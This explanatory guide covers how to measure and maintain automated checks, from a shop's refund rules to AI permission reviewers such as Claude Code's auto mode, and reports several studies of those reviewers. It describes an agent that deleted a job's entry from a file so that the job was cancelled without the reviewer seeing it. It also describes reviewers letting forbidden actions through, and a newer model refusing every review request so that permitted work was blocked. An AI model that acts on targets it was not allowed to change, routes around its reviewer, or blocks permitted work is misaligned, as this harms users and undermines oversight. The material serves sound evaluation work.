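Suppose staff examine all 139 blocked refunds and a random 500 of the 9,861 that passed, and find 40 faults in the first group and 3 in the second. Each refund in the sample represents about 20 that passed, so the 3 faults stand for about 59. The rules therefore missed an estimated 59 faults out of 99, or 60%. Dividing the 3 faults by the 43 that staff found would give only 7%, because it leaves out the likely faults among the passed refunds they didn't examine.

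Medical researchers call this mistake partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) examined it in algorithms that search health records for patients with a disease. Across 162 scenarios, ignoring that reviewers checked flagged and unflagged patients at different rates produced substantial errors. Weighting the cases by their chance of selection removed nearly all of the bias.

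Three faults are too few for a precise estimate, even after weighting. With 95% confidence, between 0.2% and 1.7% of the passed refunds are faulty, which puts the miss rate between 33% and 81%. If staff examined 5,000 passed refunds over ten days and found 30 faults, the range for the miss rate would narrow to between 51% and 68%. Examining that many would take more than 400 hours at five minutes each. The shop can save time by examining a larger share of the expensive refunds, provided it records the share examined in each price group and uses those shares to weight the results.

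Lawyers use the same method, which they call an elusion test, when software sorts documents for a court case. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan in which the plaintiff had to review a random sample that included emails matching none of the search terms. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, shows why no standard sample size works. In its example, reviewers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383 from a discard pile of 100,000, so the pile probably holds between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. That means the software missed between 1% and 9% of all relevant documents if it had already found 30,000, but between 9% and 43% if it had found only 4,000.

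Staff can also mislabel the refunds that the rules blocked. Another ACEDS article recommends sampling the piles that people have reviewed, because sampling only the discard pile can make the search look more complete than it was.

### How many cases are enough

A check that catches every planted fault may still miss some real ones. If its miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A check with a 1% miss rate has a 4.9% chance of catching all of 300 faults, so a perfect score on 300 does not rule out a miss rate of about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after no misses is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

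The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. In Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, none of the 720 attacks on each model succeeded, so by this rule the success rate should be below 0.4%. But according to Anthropic, the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repetitions of one scenario nearly always end the same way, the test has closer to 72 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 4%.

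When a check misses some of the faults, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range. If *p* is the observed miss rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Faults tested | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 300 | 51 | 17% | 13% to 22% |
| 1,000 | 170 | 17% | 15% to 19% |

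The first row matches auto mode's result on real cases of overreach. The interval covers only random sampling error, and how the cases were chosen can matter more. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

False alarms also add up across checks and over long tasks. If five checks each independently flag 1% of sound refunds, at least one check will flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of them, which is 485 sound refunds a day. If the checks tend to flag the same refunds, the share could be as low as 1%. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a task with 100 reviewed actions has about a one in three chance of at least one unnecessary block.

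### Setting a threshold from costs

Many model reviewers give a score, and the shop must choose the cutoff score at which it holds a refund. The next table compares four cutoffs, using invented error rates and the earlier costs of $3 for a hold and $48 for a wrong refund. As before, 100 of the day's 10,000 refunds are faulty.

| Setting | Faults caught | False alarms | Cost of holds | Cost of misses | Total |
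|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 95 | 1,980 | $6,225 | $240 | $6,465 |
| Cautious | 80 | 495 | $1,725 | $960 | $2,685 |
| Relaxed | 60 | 99 | $477 | $1,920 | $2,397 |
| Very relaxed | 30 | 10 | $120 | $3,360 | $3,480 |

Having no check would cost $4,800, and reviewing everything by hand would cost $30,000. The relaxed setting is cheapest, even though it misses 40 faults. Moving from relaxed to cautious would catch 20 more faults, but staff would have to examine 416 more refunds. That works out to about $62 per extra fault caught, which is more than the $48 a miss costs. Moving from cautious to very cautious costs $300 per extra fault, which would be worthwhile for a $480 coffee machine if the reviewer's error rates were the same.

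Only the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a review affects the choice. *DATUM* (2026), which calculates expected costs this way for a system that checks spatial reasoning, therefore varies that ratio from 1 to 200. This is useful when a company can't put a price on either error but can say that a miss is, for example, at least fifty times as bad as a review.

The best setting also depends on how common faults are. If the agent made half as many, moving from relaxed to cautious would cost about $122 per extra fault caught. The $3 does not count the annoyance of customers who wait for money they are owed, and counting it would favour the relaxed setting further.

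### One product, several miss rates

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that auto mode missed 17% of real overreach. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a miss rate of 81%. Both figures can be right because they come from very different cases.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The wording ranged from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to hints that some stale jobs could use attention. Each simulated system contained items the agent was allowed to change and similar items it was not, such as a colleague's job. The agent attempted 253 changes. A Claude model labelled each one by checking it against a reference list of permitted targets. A person reviewed 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

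| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer saw | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The agent can edit project files without review, and in this test some of those files controlled the simulated system. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it deleted the job's entry from the list of jobs. This cancelled the job without the reviewer seeing it. In an October 2026 test by Wu and colleagues, file operations in the working folder still skipped the reviewer.

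The skipped edits explain only part of the gap, since the reviewer also allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it saw. The rest comes largely from differences in the requests. Anthropic measured how often its reviewer missed overreach that employees had noticed in their own work. Ji and colleagues measured how often the whole system let a wrong change through when the request was vague and forbidden targets lay close by. They note that the two rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is more relevant to teams that use a coding agent for ordinary programming, and Ji and colleagues' figure is more relevant to teams that let one manage shared servers.

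It is also unclear what counts as a miss. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. But 132 of these 143 forbidden actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. A careful person with the same information couldn't have known, for instance, that "the stale jobs" meant only the user's own.

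Missing information explains these misses but doesn't fully excuse them. Anthropic's description of auto mode gives the example of an agent that is told to "cancel my job", picks the job with the closest name and gets blocked, because the user may have meant another. By that standard, a reviewer should block an agent acting on a guess about somebody else's property. Blocking more of everything wouldn't help, because the three reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and they didn't block forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

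Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request in one statement, such as a limit to files in the development area that belonged to a certain owner and project. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The other two products also improved on both measures. When the agents repeated the full tasks with these statements, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. These results are a best case, because the statements came from the reference answers and left nothing out.

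The miss rates reported for auto mode now range from 6% to 81%.

| Faulty actions in the test | Tested by | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | Anthropic | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 17% |
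| 24 forbidden actions after vague requests, newer version | Yang and colleagues | 54% |
| 142 unsafe actions after vague requests, including skipped edits | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Some of the differences reflect changes to the product between March and November, and some are due to chance. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's default reviewer three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A team that tests a model reviewer should run each case several times and report how much the results vary.

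### Protection and usability

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to let less harm through must make a guardrail less useful, by blocking harmless text, removing useful content or slowing the system down. They tested 22 setups on attacks and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and scored each setup with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

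When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to reason step by step, its score on one set of attacks rose from 0.93 to 0.98, but its score on harmless prompts that looked harmful fell from 0.96 to 0.82. The average time per attack prompt rose from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.00 on the harmless prompts and 0.01 on the attacks, roughly what a filter that let everything through would score.

The claim is too strong as a general law. NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail beat the one from Guardrails AI on both of these sets, 0.98 against 0.60 on attacks and 0.93 against 0.92 on harmless prompts, though it was slower. Yang and colleagues reduced both kinds of error just by stating the rule. The trade-off is unavoidable when a designer only moves an existing check's threshold, but much easier to avoid when the designer gives the check better information. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which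 sells one of the guardrails in the comparison, and the models they tested are now old.

### How checks go out of date

A check that passed its tests in January can fail by June even if nobody changes it. Word lists go out of date because people and products change. If the shop starts selling electric scooters, customers will report "swollen" batteries, a word that a list written for kettles didn't need.

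Policy and code stop matching when someone changes only one of them. If the shop extends its refund window from thirty days to sixty and forgets to update the script, the script will reject valid refunds while the model reviewer may be using the new policy. The mismatched limits in Wahi's system were a small example of this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which describes a system that turns legislation into fixed rules, recommends recording the source text and model version behind each set of rules. New rules must then pass test cases written by experts before they replace the old ones.

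Model reviewers change when the provider releases a new version. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review the same submissions to a machine-learning conference. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, the share of 183 papers that the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points. In a similar comparison of two Gemini models on 60 papers, the share fell by 53 points. The two Claude versions still ranked papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers, so the newer version differed mainly in being stricter. A threshold set for the old version would not have worked for the new one. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not eliminate the difference in acceptance rates.

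*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version updates it examined changed how severely models graded essays, but in no consistent direction. OpenAI warns in *Moderation*, the documentation for its free content classifier, that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so customers who rely on its scores may have to recalibrate.

Fixing the model version helps, but its behaviour can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one fixed version of Claude in June and August. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. According to the provider's documentation, the model itself doesn't change under a fixed name, but the software around it can.

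Upgrading the review model can look like an improvement if a team measures only misses. When Yang and colleagues sent Claude Code's recorded review requests to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another test, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

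Users also weaken checks by adding exceptions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had added a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule saves the user some clicking, and nothing prompts the user to remove it later. A shop has the same problem when its manager exempts regular customers from the refund limit "for Christmas", so it should give the exemption an end date.

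### A routine for upkeep

The shop should log every decision, including those that no check examined. Each entry should record the facts the check used, the verdict, the versions of the rules, instructions and model, any exception that applied, and what finally happened to the refund. Without the version numbers, staff can't tell whether a rise in blocks began with a new model or a new batch of customers.

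Each week, staff should label a random sample of passed refunds and another of blocked ones, without seeing the verdicts. Two people should label some of the same cases to show whether they agree on what the policy means.

Before changing a rule, an instruction or a model, the shop should run a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of labelled cases and compares the new verdicts with the old. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set of cases each time and measuring the share of verdicts that change. A changed verdict may be an improvement, so somebody has to read each one. The people who tune the check shouldn't see all the test cases. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's improvements to auto mode, it withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier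 version had caught.

The shop should also repeat the fixed cases when it has changed nothing. On a dashboard, a change in the reviewer can look the same as a change in the customers or the agent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains how repeating the cases separates the two. New customers or a worse agent can't affect old cases with fixed human labels, so a shift in the verdicts on those cases must come from the reviewer. In a trial with a real change of model, Li's method identified the reviewer as the source in all 60 runs. The common practice of running a standard significance test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each extra test is another chance to be wrong. A small shop can avoid this by testing on dates fixed in advance and correcting for the number of tests.

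| What has gone wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| The word list is out of date | Missed messages in the weekly sample share words that aren't on the list |
| The code no longer matches the policy | Staff keep overturning blocks by the same rule, often from the date of a policy change |
| The model reviewer has changed | Verdicts shift on the fixed cases |
| The agent or the customers have changed | The weekly sample contains more faults, but verdicts on the fixed cases stay the same |
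| Exceptions have spread | A growing share of refunds skips the checks |
| Staff approve without reading | Planted faults in their queue get through |
| A check has stopped running | Its flags drop to zero |

A week without flags can also mean that nothing went wrong. To find out whether the check still works, the shop can submit a refund it knows is faulty through the live system each morning, using a test account that cannot send money.
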